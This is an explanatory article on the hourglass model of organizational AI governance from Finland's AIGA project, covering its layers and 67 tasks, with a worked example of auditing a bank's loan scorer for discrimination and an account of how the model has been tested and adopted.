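# The hourglass model of organizational AI governance

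## What problem does the hourglass model address, and how is it built?

The hourglass model of organizational AI governance is a framework that describes how laws, ethical principles and public expectations can shape work on particular AI systems in organizations that develop or use them. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, which they released in June 2022 and revised in February 2023 as part of AIGA, a Finnish research project on AI governance and auditing. All four authors worked at the University of Turku, Mika Viljanen in the law faculty and the others in the school of economics.

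The model has three layers. The environmental layer holds demands from outside the organization. The organizational layer holds management's decisions about what the organization wants from AI and which risks it will accept. In the AI system layer, people govern each system day by day. Demands pass from the environmental layer through the organizational layer to the AI system layer, which the paper compares to sand running through the neck of an hourglass.

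### Many principles, few procedures

By 2022, organizations had plenty of ethical advice about AI. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents from companies, governments, research institutes and international bodies. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. The documents diverged substantially on how to act on the principles.

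Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, argued that the debate about AI ethics had focused on the "what" and neglected the "how". They cited a survey in which 79% of tech workers said they would like practical resources for ethical questions. They noted that most guidelines implied that technical solutions existed, but very few explained any. They also warned of "ethics shopping", in which an organization picks the principles that justify what it already does, and "ethics bluewashing", in which it makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to look ethical. Having many principles but no procedures makes both fairly easy.

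A bank that wants to use AI to score loan applicants can publicly promise that the system will be fair. But that promise doesn't specify who checks the data, which measure of fairness applies, who can block the launch, or what happens if approval rates for some group shift a year later. The bank has to decide all of this, and in 2022 the ethics literature offered little guidance on how.

Morley and colleagues set out to help developers by sorting existing tools and methods by the stage of machine learning development at which each is useful. The Turku group wrote for the organizations where developers work. They thought most governance models covered only particular concerns, such as fairness or transparency, or particular stages, such as design. An organization has to deal with all the concerns together for as long as the system runs.

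This criticism applies more to the literature than to organizations, some of which had already begun developing their own practices. Seppälä, Birkstedt and Mäntymäki (2021), in *From Ethical AI Principles to Governed AI*, interviewed experts in organizations that deployed AI systems. They found four sets of practices for acting on ethical principles: governance, AI design and development, building competence and knowledge, and communication with stakeholders. Only AI design and development is engineering, which is a reason to want a model of the whole organization and not just a better toolkit. Two of the three interviewers later co-wrote the hourglass paper, so the study is better read as groundwork for the model than as independent support for it.

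### What the authors mean by AI governance

*Defining organizational AI governance* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022), published four months before the hourglass paper by the same four authors, defines AI governance as "a system of rules, practices, processes, and technological tools". Its purpose is to ensure that an organization's use of AI fits the organization's strategies, objectives and values, complies with the law, and meets the ethical AI principles the organization follows.

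The Turku researchers' definition of AI governance corrects earlier ones. Schneider and colleagues had defined AI governance for businesses by whether the technology served the firm's strategies and objectives, which largely left out ethics and regulation. Winfield and Jirotka had asked for "the highest standards of behavior", which the Turku researchers thought too loosely specified. Their definition adds legal requirements, ethical principles and technological tools, such as software for detecting bias, to the business definition.

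In this definition, "system" means that the parts of AI governance should work together, so that bias testing, for instance, benefits from involving affected people in design. "Use" covers all engagement with AI in the organization's operations, from first defining a use case to disposing of the system. A bank that buys its loan scorer from a vendor therefore has AI to govern, as does one that builds its own. Strategy, law and ethics can impose different requirements on the same system, so the authors expect trade-offs and ask organizations to consider them carefully.

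The ethical part of the definition refers to the principles that the organization itself follows, so an organization that adopts few principles has few ethical requirements to meet, although the law still binds it. Similarly, the appendix to the 2023 version of the model describes the framework as "value-agnostic", meaning that it gives no ethical stance priority. The framework may be neutral between moral theories, but it still includes some values, since the appendix also says it should help produce transparent, accountable, fair and non-maleficent systems.

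Most organizations of any size already have several kinds of governance, so Mäntymäki and colleagues place AI governance within two of them, corporate governance and IT governance, instead of making it free-standing. Corporate governance is the outermost and sets the rules for how a firm deals with its shareholders and other stakeholders. IT governance is part of corporate governance and determines who may make decisions about information technology and who is accountable for them. AI governance is part of IT governance because AI systems are IT systems. Data governance, which does the same for an organization's data, overlaps only partly with AI governance. AI systems take in and produce data, but the models and algorithms in between may fall outside data governance as organizations usually understand it.

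This placement is meant to avoid duplicate procedures. A bank that already has a procedure for approving new software, for example, should extend it to AI rather than create a second one. The authors think AI needs some separate tools for now, because AI systems learn and change in ways ordinary software doesn't, but they accept that IT governance may eventually cover the whole subject. Mäntymäki (2022), in a summary of *Defining organizational AI governance*, adds that the definition covers the governance of AI and excludes the use of algorithms to govern.

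The definition paper concludes that a definition is only a first step and that organizations need a framework describing the processes and structures to put in place. The hourglass model is the authors' attempt at such a framework.

### Three earlier layered schemes

The idea of dividing AI governance into layers was not new, and the hourglass paper builds on three earlier versions.

The oldest of these models, presented in *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017), covers the whole of society. It borrows the idea of layers from the internet, whose designers split a complicated system so that people could work on one layer without analysing all the others. The model places three layers between society and AI applications. The technical layer, at the bottom, consists of data, algorithms and the standards for them. The ethical layer above it holds principles for judging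 what an algorithm does. For example, an insurer whose system charges some customers more because of their age or gender would violate the principle of equal treatment. The social and legal layer, at the top, creates institutions and assigns responsibility for regulation. The model helps people see what kinds of rules there are and how they might support one another, but it doesn't set out specific tasks for a manager at the insurer.

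*Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) comes closer to what that manager needs, because its levels are groups of people who can act. Software teams keep audit trails, test for bias and build interfaces that explain the system's output. Organizations build a safety culture through leadership, hiring and training, reports of failures and near misses, and internal review boards. Above both, independent bodies oversee an industry and certify its products.

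A third scheme, from *Ethical Management of Artificial Intelligence* (Brendel, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021), divides the work by the kind of decision, using a standard distinction from management studies. Strategic decisions set the long-term direction, including the organization's main ethical commitments; tactical decisions turn that direction into medium-term plans; operational decisions carry the plans out. Brendel and colleagues warned that in any such hierarchy, the staff who notice an AI system overstepping an ethical boundary in daily use are far from the people who set the strategy and may not feel comfortable raising the problem. They concluded that feedback from lower levels is essential to the scheme.

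Mäntymäki and colleagues accept all three ways of dividing up AI governance and add their own, which starts from the AI system as the thing to govern. They define an AI system as information technology that includes AI, together with the people, work routines and institutions around it. One organization may run several such systems, and one environment contains many organizations. The layers are therefore nested, with the system at the centre, supported by the organization and its environment.

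The model therefore rearranges the earlier categories. Shneiderman's three levels carry over almost directly, with industry oversight moving into the environment and the software team's work into the AI system layer. Gasser and Almeida's ethical layer is divided between the environment, which includes principles published by outside bodies, and the organization's management, which includes the values the organization adopts. This helps the bank see which layer each question belongs to. It can take its loan scorer, fraud detector and customer chatbot one at a time and ask what the law requires for each, what the bank's own policy requires, and who is responsible for meeting those requirements.

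### The layers from top to bottom

The environmental layer contains three kinds of demand, which the authors list roughly from the most binding to the least.

Hard law comes first, and the paper concentrates on the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. The authors checked each element of the model against the draft. They chose the Act because they considered EU policy more developed than American legislation and expected that other regions might adopt compatible rules. They also point out that data protection rules and rules for particular applications already covered many AI systems. An organization's first duty is therefore to find out which laws apply to which of its systems. The model's procedures assume that AI is used lawfully and offer no way to weigh the law against other goals.

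Principles and guidelines, the documents that Jobin and colleagues counted, come second. The hourglass paper describes them as often ill-defined and potentially contradictory. An organization can ignore them without breaking the law.

The third category is pressure from stakeholders such as customers, citizens and investors. The paper has the least evidence for this category. It cites research on how aware people are of privacy issues but reports none on their awareness of AI governance. In its assessment, investors, who increasingly screen companies on environmental and social criteria, still knew little about AI governance. The ranking is a simplification, as the paper says. A large client that writes an AI guideline into a contract makes a voluntary guideline binding on its supplier, and the three categories have no obvious place for this.

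In the organizational layer, management has two tasks. Strategic alignment means deciding what the organization wants from AI as a whole and fitting that to its other strategies, then providing the necessary money, skills and training. Value alignment means stating the organization's values and ethical principles and making sure its AI systems comply with them, whereas in AI research the term usually refers to the technical problem of giving an AI system human values. Value alignment also covers the effects of AI systems on different groups of people, and it requires management to declare a risk tolerance, meaning how much legal, reputational and other risk it will accept.

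The model includes risk tolerance because values conflict. Collecting more data about applicants might let the bank score them faster and more accurately, but it would reduce their privacy, and a commitment to both efficiency and privacy does not settle how much data to collect. If management does not decide, a developer will by default. Separating strategy from values matters because these can conflict too. A loan scorer could serve the bank's growth plans very well and still treat people in a way the bank has promised to avoid.

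At the AI system layer, designers and developers put the outside requirements and management's instructions into effect. This layer is by far the most detailed part of the model, with eight components that the 2023 version divides into 67 tasks.

### How demands and information move

The main route down the hourglass has two stages. In the first, which the paper calls "processing input", the organization works out what outside demands mean for its business. The bank's lawyers read discrimination law, and its management decides which guidelines to adopt and what error rates to accept. In the second stage, "implementation", the people responsible for each system turn those decisions into concrete measures, such as a test that the loan scorer must pass before launch.

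A second route runs straight from the environment to the AI system, because many legal and ethical requirements concern systems directly. The paper's example is documentation. If the law requires technical documentation for a credit-scoring system, the team has to write it, and management has no trade-off to weigh. This route skips the management decision but still involves the organization, since someone must give the team time and check the result.

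Those who govern individual systems must also report up to the organization so that management keeps an overview of everything it runs. Without these reports, management could not tell whether its systems were staying within its declared risk tolerance. The reporting could fail if, as Brendel and colleagues worry, people close to a system see a problem and keep quiet. The hourglass paper's account of its layers says that this information needs to flow, but does not discuss why it might fail to.

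Finally, the organization can try to change the demands it faces. The paper calls this "communication and engagement", and it might involve answering a government consultation, helping to write an industry standard or explaining the organization's systems to customers. This fits a little awkwardly with the paper's description of the environment as forces that an organization cannot directly influence. The description presumably means that the organization can argue its case but somebody else decides. The same arrow would also cover lobbying to weaken a law, which the model does not distinguish from explaining a loan decision more clearly.

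The paper describes no direct route upward from an AI system to the people it affects. An applicant whom the loan scorer rejects can complain to the bank, or join with others to exert stakeholder pressure, which enters at the top of the model. The operational tasks include explaining decisions and letting people contest them, but the overall picture shows no separate path for the applicant.

### What the hourglass image conveys

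In the hourglass image, the grains of sand are demands from the environment, and the neck is the work of translating them. The image illustrates the paper's central claim that a principle has no effect on an AI system until someone in the organization turns it into a procedure. Many varied demands have to pass through one organization with limited staff and attention, and if none get through, its AI systems don't change. The paper also uses the moving sand to suggest that governance is continuous, because laws and expectations keep changing.

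The hourglass image leaves out both upward flows, since sand only falls, and the direct route from law to system, since every grain passes through the neck. Sand also stays the same as it falls, whereas translation is meant to turn "be fair" into a specific test, with a threshold and a person responsible for it. The drawing puts the neck at the organizational layer, where managers predominate, but according to the text, translation may happen anywhere from management and chief AI officers to development teams. The paper calls its account of what connects the layers an "initial sketch" and leaves the mechanisms to later research.

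## What does the model ask an organization to do for each AI system?

In the appendix to the 2023 version, Mäntymäki and colleagues number the 67 tasks of the AI system layer T1 to T67 and sort them into the layer's eight components. The table below follows that numbering because the summary in the main text omits T13, the task of approving a system for use.

| Component | Tasks | Number | What the organization does |
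|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI system | T1–T16 | 16 | Registers the system, defines its purpose and users, sets performance targets, approves it and tracks it in use |
| B. Algorithms | T17–T30 | 14 | Does much the same for each algorithm inside the system |
| C. Data operations | T31–T39 | 9 | Checks its right to use the data, the data's quality and what the data might stand in for |
| D. Risk and impacts | T40–T48 | 9 | Assesses possible harm and discrimination, reduces them and measures the system's effects in use |
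| E. Transparency, explainability and contestability | T49–T53 | 5 | Finds out who needs explanations and gives people a way to contest decisions |
| F. Accountability and ownership | T54–T56 | 3 | Names the people who answer for AI |
| G. Development and operations | T57–T59 | 3 | Sets up workflows and sign-offs and connects them to its other governance |
| H. Compliance | T60–T67 | 8 | Finds the relevant laws, designs the system to fit them and keeps checking that it does |

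Most tasks are only a few lines long. They typically name a person and what that person should ensure, often with the condition that the result "aligns with the organization's values and risk tolerance". Under T3, for example, the person responsible for a system ensures that the organization documents the system's purpose and other possible uses, that the intended use fits the organization's values and risk tolerance, and that someone takes steps against misuse. This repeated condition is how management's decisions in the organizational layer affect individual systems.

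The appendix contains much less about method. Under T12, the organization should develop "appropriate verification and validation methods". The appendix gives some general advice, such as testing on real-world data not used for training, and leaves the rest to the organization.

Components A and B overlap a good deal. For a bank, the AI system would be the whole loan scorer, and the algorithm would be the model that calculates the score. Separating them makes sense because one algorithm may serve several systems, and a bank may buy an algorithm it cannot inspect. Under T27, the bank should then review whatever documentation it can get and decide whether using the algorithm would exceed its risk tolerance or break the law. It could therefore reject an algorithm because it can't find out enough about it.

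One of the more demanding tasks is T32, in the data component, which requires the organization to understand how its data sort people into categories and which items might act as proxies for others. A postcode, for instance, can reveal a lot about an applicant's language or ethnic background even if the bank never records either. If a system makes decisions about people, the organization should also assess the risks of discrimination, misidentification and cultural insensitivity.

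Under the hourglass model, an organization should start work on components E and H early, partly for financial reasons. If it finds out late that its system needs an explanation feature, or that a law rules out the design, it may lose the money it has spent. Developers should therefore consult the lawyers before making any design decision with serious legal consequences (T62), and the organization should ask at the start who will expect explanations (T49). It then designs procedures through which people can contest decisions, although only "to an appropriate degree" (T50).

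### From design to review

Six of the eight components follow the same sequence; the exceptions are "accountability and ownership" and "development and operations". The organization plans and designs, verifies the result before launch, monitors it in use and reviews it at intervals. Many tasks come in pairs, one for planning a check and one for carrying it out. For example, T10 covers designing performance monitoring, and T15 covers the monitoring itself. T46 and T47 are the equivalent pair for impacts, as are T63 and T66 for compliance. Because of this repetition, someone who has worked through component A will find much of the rest of the 67-task list familiar.

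Monitoring and review catch different problems. In monitoring, staff or software compare figures with thresholds the organization has already set. In a review, or "health check", the organization reopens its earlier decisions. Under T11, it re-examines the system's purpose, users, surroundings, metrics, version control and monitoring, as well as the health checks themselves. If the bank began to offer student loans, monitoring might still show normal figures even though nobody had designed the scorer for students. A health check should reveal that problem.

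The stages come from a life cycle that an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, set out in 2019 with four phases: "design, data and models"; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The headings in the appendix put 40 of the 67 tasks under design, 13 under verification and validation, and 14 under operation and monitoring. Deployment has no heading, and the decision to approve a system comes under verification and validation.

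These counts reflect the paper's argument that design is critical, because that is when an organization learns what it is dealing with and decides who will do what. They are a weaker guide to effort, since the bank may define the scorer's purpose only once but has to repeat the 14 operational tasks for as long as the scorer runs. The phases also don't have to follow a strict order, so a bank that changes its model goes back to design.

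Accountability and development work comes mostly at the start because an organization appoints an owner or sets up an approval procedure once, whereas it has to keep measuring performance. Mäntymäki and colleagues call these components "front-heavy" but note that both still matter later. However, the appendix has no task for checking that a system still has a competent owner, and T11 doesn't list ownership for review. If the scorer's owner left the bank, the bank would have no scheduled check for a missing owner.

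The 2024 revision of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a longer AI life cycle, which includes adapting existing models to specific tasks and retiring systems. The hourglass model covers retirement only briefly. The register lists retired systems (T1), the owner oversees the decision to retire a system (T55), and the organization sets up a workflow for retirement (T58). The hourglass model has no separate tasks for adapting an existing model. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on another company's language model would have to rely on the hourglass model's allowances for algorithms it cannot fully inspect.

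### Who does the work, and who acts on a breach

The three tasks in component F create three roles. The Head of AI (T54) oversees all the organization's AI. This person makes sure that the organization registers each new system and considers whether it can fit the organization's values (T2), sets up common workflows (T57 and T58) and connects AI governance with other kinds of governance (T59). The AI System Owner (T55) oversees decisions about one system from development to retirement. The Algorithm Owner (T56) does the same for one algorithm, in cooperation with the other two. All three need adequate authority and resources, and enough knowledge to make "informed risk-reward decisions". These roles need not be full-time jobs, so one person in a small firm could presumably hold all three.

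When monitoring reveals a breach, the AI System Owner nearly always has to act. This applies to the system's performance and version control (T14 to T16), its impacts (T47 and T48) and its legal compliance (T66 and T67). It even applies to algorithms, where the Algorithm Owner makes sure that the monitoring happens but the AI System Owner responds to what it reveals (T28 to T30). The appendix is not quite consistent here, since T25 makes the Algorithm Owner responsible for responding to a failed algorithm health check, while T30 makes the AI System Owner responsible. An organization that adopts the list would have to decide which of them responds.

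Putting one person in charge makes it harder for everyone to assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. It also leaves a lot to that person's judgement. The owner should "initiate appropriate measures", but the appendix does not specify whether to switch the system off, how quickly to act, or whether to tell the Head of AI.

Before launch, lawyers help the owner design and carry out the discrimination checks (T43) and conduct the compliance assessment (T65), and ethics advisers join the first assessment of harms if the risk is more than negligible (T40). The tasks for responding to a breach give neither group a role. An organization can add these roles on its own initiative when it designs the workflows for handling problems that T10 and T46 require.

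### An invented example: a bank's loan scorer

Suppose a bank in Finland plans to score loan applicants with a machine learning system. Its customers belong to two language groups, one larger than the other. The bank and all figures here are invented.

The requirement not to discriminate starts with the law. Finland's *Non-discrimination Act* (2014) applies to private as well as public activities, so it binds the bank, and a separate act covers discrimination based on gender. Management then states that the bank will tolerate only a low risk of treating groups of applicants unequally, but a developer can't yet test the scorer against that statement.

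The bank enters the scorer in its register of AI systems and gives it an identifier (T1). The AI System Owner, who runs consumer lending, arranges a first assessment of possible harms (T40). It covers harm to applicants whom the scorer might wrongly reject and wider effects, such as one community ending up with less access to credit. Because a refused loan can seriously affect someone's life, the bank goes on to the fuller assessment of health, safety and fundamental rights (T42). An organization assessing a system that sorts spare parts in a warehouse could probably stop at T40.

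The next task is non-discrimination assurance (T43), in which the bank and its lawyers check the scorer's outputs. The bank decides to divide the smaller language group's approval rate by the larger group's, and sets a minimum ratio of 0.80. It uses the same ratio to measure the scorer's impact in use (T45), and designs the monitoring (T46) so that software calculates the ratio every quarter and alerts the owner if it falls below the minimum.

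In tests, the scorer approves 51% of applicants from the smaller group and 60% from the larger. The ratio is 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 0.85, which is above the floor. The legal department carries out its compliance assessment (T65). This is the only task description that uses "must" rather than "should" for what an owner has to ensure. The owner then reviews all the documentation, finds the impacts acceptable and approves the scorer (T13).

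In the first quarter of use, the bank approves 1,800 of 4,000 applicants from the smaller group (45%) and 3,600 of 6,000 from the larger (60%), so the ratio of approval rates has fallen to 0.75. The monitoring (T47) sets off the alert, and the owner must act.

The owner could suspend the scorer, pass rejected applications to loan officers, or keep it running while analysts look for a cause in the data. Approving another 120 people from the smaller group or rejecting another 225 from the larger one would bring the ratio back to 0.80, but the extra rejections would help nobody. Since both changes produce the same ratio, the owner has to find out why it fell before deciding how to raise it. If the repair produces a materially new version of the scorer, the lawyers assess it again and the owner decides again whether to approve it.

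The impact health check (T48) takes place on schedule, with or without an alert. It lets the owner consider whether the bank is measuring the right thing or should, for instance, also compare age groups.

The bank chose the metric and the floor itself, since the hourglass model doesn't specify either. If the bank had set the floor at 0.90, it would have completed the same tasks but stopped the launch. It could also have compared how often the scorer rejects people in each group who would have repaid, which might have led to a different decision.

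### The floor and the law

The figure of 0.80 comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio of approval rates is not the legal test of discrimination. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how computer scientists turned the rule into a general metric and built it into popular fairness software. A development team could easily take the number from a toolkit without knowing its origin.

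"Disparate impact" is the US legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. According to Watkins and colleagues, a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. They also consider which population is the right comparison, whether the practice caused the disparity, and whether the business had a good enough reason for the practice. In lending, a regulator may ask whether a less discriminatory model would have served the lender well enough.

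If the invented bank's tests had covered 4,000 and 6,000 applicants, as many as it had in the first quarter, the gap between 51% and 60% would have been about nine standard errors, far too large to put down to chance. A result that cleared the bank's own floor could therefore still be strong statistical evidence against the bank.

The rule's official standing in the United States is also weak. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on discrimination at work, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". The federal government's personnel agency, OPM, removed references to the hiring guidelines from its regulations after the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful (OPM, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact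 Guidance* reports that the Commission is also close to abandoning the guidelines.

For credit, the change goes beyond the rule of thumb. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) will no longer use disparate impact to identify discriminatory lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The new rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). An American bank with a 0.80 floor would then be following its own policy rather than a CFPB requirement.

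In Finland in 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, his score was based on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and depended on how common poor credit records were among people like him. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not look into his income. He would have met the criteria for the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

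Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice in March 2018. It found direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered the company to tell the applicant how the automated decision worked, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. In the hourglass model, such an explanation belongs to component E.

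Tasks T32, on what the data stand in for, and T43, on discrimination, are the most likely to have caught Svea Ekonomi's problem. Under T43, Mäntymäki and colleagues cite Finnish equality law as an example. Under that law, treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as age or language is discrimination, even if the rule appears neutral, unless a law requires it or it is a proportionate way to reach an acceptable aim. A bank that neglected these two tasks could report a ratio well above 0.80 every quarter while running a scorer that the tribunal would prohibit.

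## How was the model tested, and who has used it?

The Turku researchers developed the hourglass model with companies and tested it with a large Finnish financial firm, but their paper doesn't describe the test. Outside their project, a small team at a Finnish university of applied sciences assessed the task list on paper and thought highly of it. No organization appears to have published measured results from using the model.

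Companies that help build a framework can point out steps that wouldn't work for them, and a reader can check whether the framework covers a law's requirements. But neither can show whether a bank that completes the framework's tasks treats its loan applicants better. Citations are even weaker evidence, because a researcher can cite a framework without trying it.

### The AIGA project

Business Finland, the government agency that funds innovation, paid for the research through its AI Business programme, as Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues acknowledge in *AI governance*. AIGA's total budget was about €4.25 million, according to the University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*. The partners were the universities of Turku and Helsinki, the Finnish Tax Administration and five companies: Aivan Innovations, DAIN Studios, Siili Solutions, Solita and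 Talent Base. Most of the companies sell consulting on data, software or AI.

The partners wanted to work out governance practices together and to learn how to turn those practices into products and services. In the University of Turku's *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Outi Keski-Äijö, the head of AI Business at Business Finland, said she expected AIGA to lead to products that would reduce the risks of AI and to help Finnish AI businesses. Some of the companies also contributed money. The University of Helsinki's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing* lists about €300,000 from Business Finland, €15,000 from DAIN Studios and €10,000 from Solita for the university's part of the work, so the two companies supplied roughly 8% of that funding.

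The companies' involvement probably explains why so much of the task list looks like ordinary software work, with owners, version control and sign-offs. It also made the model more practical than a purely academic framework would be. However, none of the partners was a neutral judge of the result, and a consultancy that hopes to sell governance services has little incentive to keep the task list short.

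Siili (2022) wrote that the project had let it research real client cases and examine issues such as transparency, where public bodies have particular demands. It also offered in the article to help clients assess or implement their AI governance. Siili may well have tried parts of the model on the client cases, but it didn't report what it found.

### The test at a financial company

Mäntymäki and colleagues describe the test in half a sentence, saying they "tested it with a large Finnish financial sector company". They don't name the company or say which AI systems the test covered, how long it took, or what anyone changed as a result. They also say they repeatedly developed and tested the components of the AI system layer with AI practitioners, but give no details of that work either.

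"Tested" could therefore mean that the company carried out every task on a working credit model, or that some of its managers briefly commented on a diagram. None of AIGA's listed partners is a large financial company, so the test probably involved an outside firm, perhaps a client of one of the consultancies.

A financial company is a sensible place to try the model, since AI can do serious harm in lending and insurance. It is also a fairly easy place, because large banks and insurers already have compliance departments and are used to documenting their decisions for regulators. Even a detailed and favourable report from such a company would not show whether a firm with 20 employees could use the model.

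The paper's other check was to compare the model with the April 2021 draft of the AI Act. Anyone can repeat this comparison because both documents are public, but the paper's main table gives little help because it matches each component to a body of research, such as data governance or algorithmic accountability, and not to articles of the draft.

The check also covers only the draft Act. The EU adopted the final Act in 2024 with substantial changes, including rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie most chatbots. An organization that relied on the 2023 task list would have to repeat the comparison with the final Act.

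### From 34 processes to 67 tasks

The model changed between the two versions of the paper. In the June 2022 version, Mäntymäki and colleagues listed three to six processes for each component, 34 in all, and referred readers to a website for a longer list. In the February 2023 version, they included the 67 tasks and described each one in the appendix.

Of the 33 additions, 20 were in two components. Entries for the AI system rose from 5 to 16, and those for algorithms rose from 5 to 14. Accountability and development stayed at three entries each. The new entries in the table include regular health checks, as well as identifiers for systems and algorithms.

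The changes to the risk component probably matter more to the people an AI system affects. The June table had a single entry for analysing risks and impacts. The 2023 list splits this work into several tasks, including a separate check for discrimination (T43). A bank using only the June table would have known to analyse the risks of its loan scorer, but it could easily have overlooked discrimination.

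The June table had an entry for integrating legal and advisory functions into development. The 2023 list drops that entry and instead involves lawyers at particular points, such as before major design decisions (T62). It also replaces a general entry on allocating tasks and roles with an entry on the Head of AI (T54).

The sentence about the financial company is the same in both versions, so the test must have taken place by June 2022. The company could have used the 34 processes, the longer list on the website, or little more than the three layers, so it isn't safe to treat the test as evidence for the 67 tasks in their final form.

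The paper makes fairly modest claims about the model. The June 2022 version called the model's practical implications "significant" because it was intended to help organizations, but the revision dropped that word. Both versions describe the paper as only an overview and call for case studies of how organizations govern AI in practice.

### Requirements for any framework

In a conference paper, *Designing an AI governance framework*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2023) gave more detail on how they designed a framework. They used design science, an approach in which researchers build something to solve a practical problem and draw general lessons from building it. Markus Philipp Zimmer joined the four who wrote the hourglass paper.

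They began with premises from earlier research, then reported the design method they had used in a project with industry, and derived seven "meta-requirements" from these. A meta-requirement sets out what any framework for AI governance ought to provide, whereas the ordinary requirements in the hourglass model apply to an organization, for example that it should register its AI systems. They stressed that a framework has to reflect the characteristics of AI, the contexts in which organizations use it, and the different sources of requirements.

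The hourglass model fits this description well, since it includes a task on proxies in data and has separate categories of outside demand. But a good fit is to be expected, because much the same people produced the model and the meta-requirements. The meta-requirements are more useful for comparing the hourglass model with other frameworks than for testing whether it works.

### A desk study for the DYNAMO project

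Burns, Edelberg and colleagues give the clearest outside assessment in *AI Governance*, a short work-in-progress paper from 2025. Most of them are at Laurea University of Applied Sciences, and they wrote it for DYNAMO, an EU-funded project developing AI tools to help hospitals, energy producers and shipping withstand cyberattacks. They had meant to design their own governance structure but came across AIGA's and examined that instead.

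They asked whether the framework could guide DYNAMO towards compliance with the AI Act and encourage ethical practice. They read the Turku group's publications and the European Commission's guidance on the Act, and concluded that the task list "provides excellent guidance" on the Act's requirements for developing AI. They also liked that DYNAMO was early enough in its development to build the tasks into its work.

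This is encouraging, especially as the authors had no obvious stake in AIGA. But the paper is only four pages long and doesn't check which tasks meet each of the Act's requirements. Part of its case is that the Turku researchers had paid close attention to the emerging law, which they had already said themselves. To that extent, the study repeats the developers' own legal check without testing it.

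Burns and colleagues also put the whole of DYNAMO in the Act's high-risk category because it operates in critical sectors. The Act classifies each system largely by what it is for, so some of DYNAMO's tools might face lighter rules. The project would work this out for each system as part of the hourglass model's compliance tasks (T60 and T61).

The team noted that some of DYNAMO's algorithms didn't exist yet, and that almost all of them would depend on the situation in which people used them. The task list could therefore guide the project only in general terms, and the team expected to do most of the governance "on the fly". Their next steps were to put the framework into practice and test whether it worked.

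### Looking for adopters

The Finnish Tax Administration would be a likely adopter of the hourglass model, since it was an AIGA partner and uses a lot of AI. *AI in Finnish Tax Administration* (Pikkarainen, 2026) lists chatbots for taxpayers and officials, a system that helps choose whom to audit, and work on drafting decisions on appeals. The agency has had its own ethical principles for AI since 2018, two years before AIGA began. In 2024, after AIGA had ended, it started a programme that includes developing an AI governance model.

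The agency probably hadn't taken over a complete governance model from AIGA, since it needed to develop one in 2024. Its staff may still have used what they learned in the project. In *The Tax Administration’s principles for responsible use of AI*, the agency describes AI governance as embedded in its operating principles. Pikkarainen mentions the first measurable gains from generative AI, but these come from using the technology and don't show how well the agency governs it.

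Finland's State Treasury, which manages government debt and pays various kinds of compensation, has published its governance model in more detail. According to *Tekoälyn hallinta* ("AI governance"; Hotti and Mäki, 2025), the model's designers looked at frameworks recommended on the European AI Alliance, a forum set up by the European Commission, as well as material from the consulting firm Gartner and scientific databases. To assess each use of AI, they chose or adapted seven forms and spreadsheets from a working group of Finnish government data protection specialists.

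Like the hourglass model, the Treasury's model separates binding law from voluntary guidelines and begins with an inventory of AI systems and their owners. Its definition of AI governance, borrowed from a page on the European AI Alliance, closely resembles the Turku group's, so the Turku wording may have reached the Treasury indirectly. That would suggest that the definition influenced the Treasury's model, but not that the three layers or the 67 tasks did.

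The two models give the main decisions to different people. The hourglass model relies on the AI System Owner, while the Treasury makes its IT management group accountable for both approval and monitoring, and a technical platform team does the work. The service owner assesses the proposed use, is consulted about approval and is only informed about monitoring. Hotti and Mäki don't report results either, because the Treasury still had to work out much of the detail by assessing actual uses.

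Another Finnish organization commissioned a thesis, *Tekoälyn hallintamallin viitekehys ISO 42001-standardia hyödyntäen* ("A framework for an AI governance model using the ISO 42001 standard"), and chose with its author to start from ISO 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for managing AI across an organization. The thesis combines these requirements with those of the AI Act and with the organization's own strategy, which is close to what the hourglass model calls processing input. An organization can evidently arrive at the same general approach without using the hourglass model.

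These are only a few cases, all from Finland, and an organization could be using the 67 tasks without having told anyone, since companies often keep their internal procedures private. But a wider survey from the time also shows no sign of a rapid change in practice. Solita, an AIGA partner, published its *State of Sustainable AI report* in September 2023, after the project ended, based on conversations with 26 public and private organizations in 15 industries. It found that ethical principles for AI existed but practices were rare, and that organizations had not settled who should be responsible for the subject. Solita also thought existing procedures for data governance and risk management were a good foundation, which agrees with the Turku group's advice to extend the governance an organization already has.

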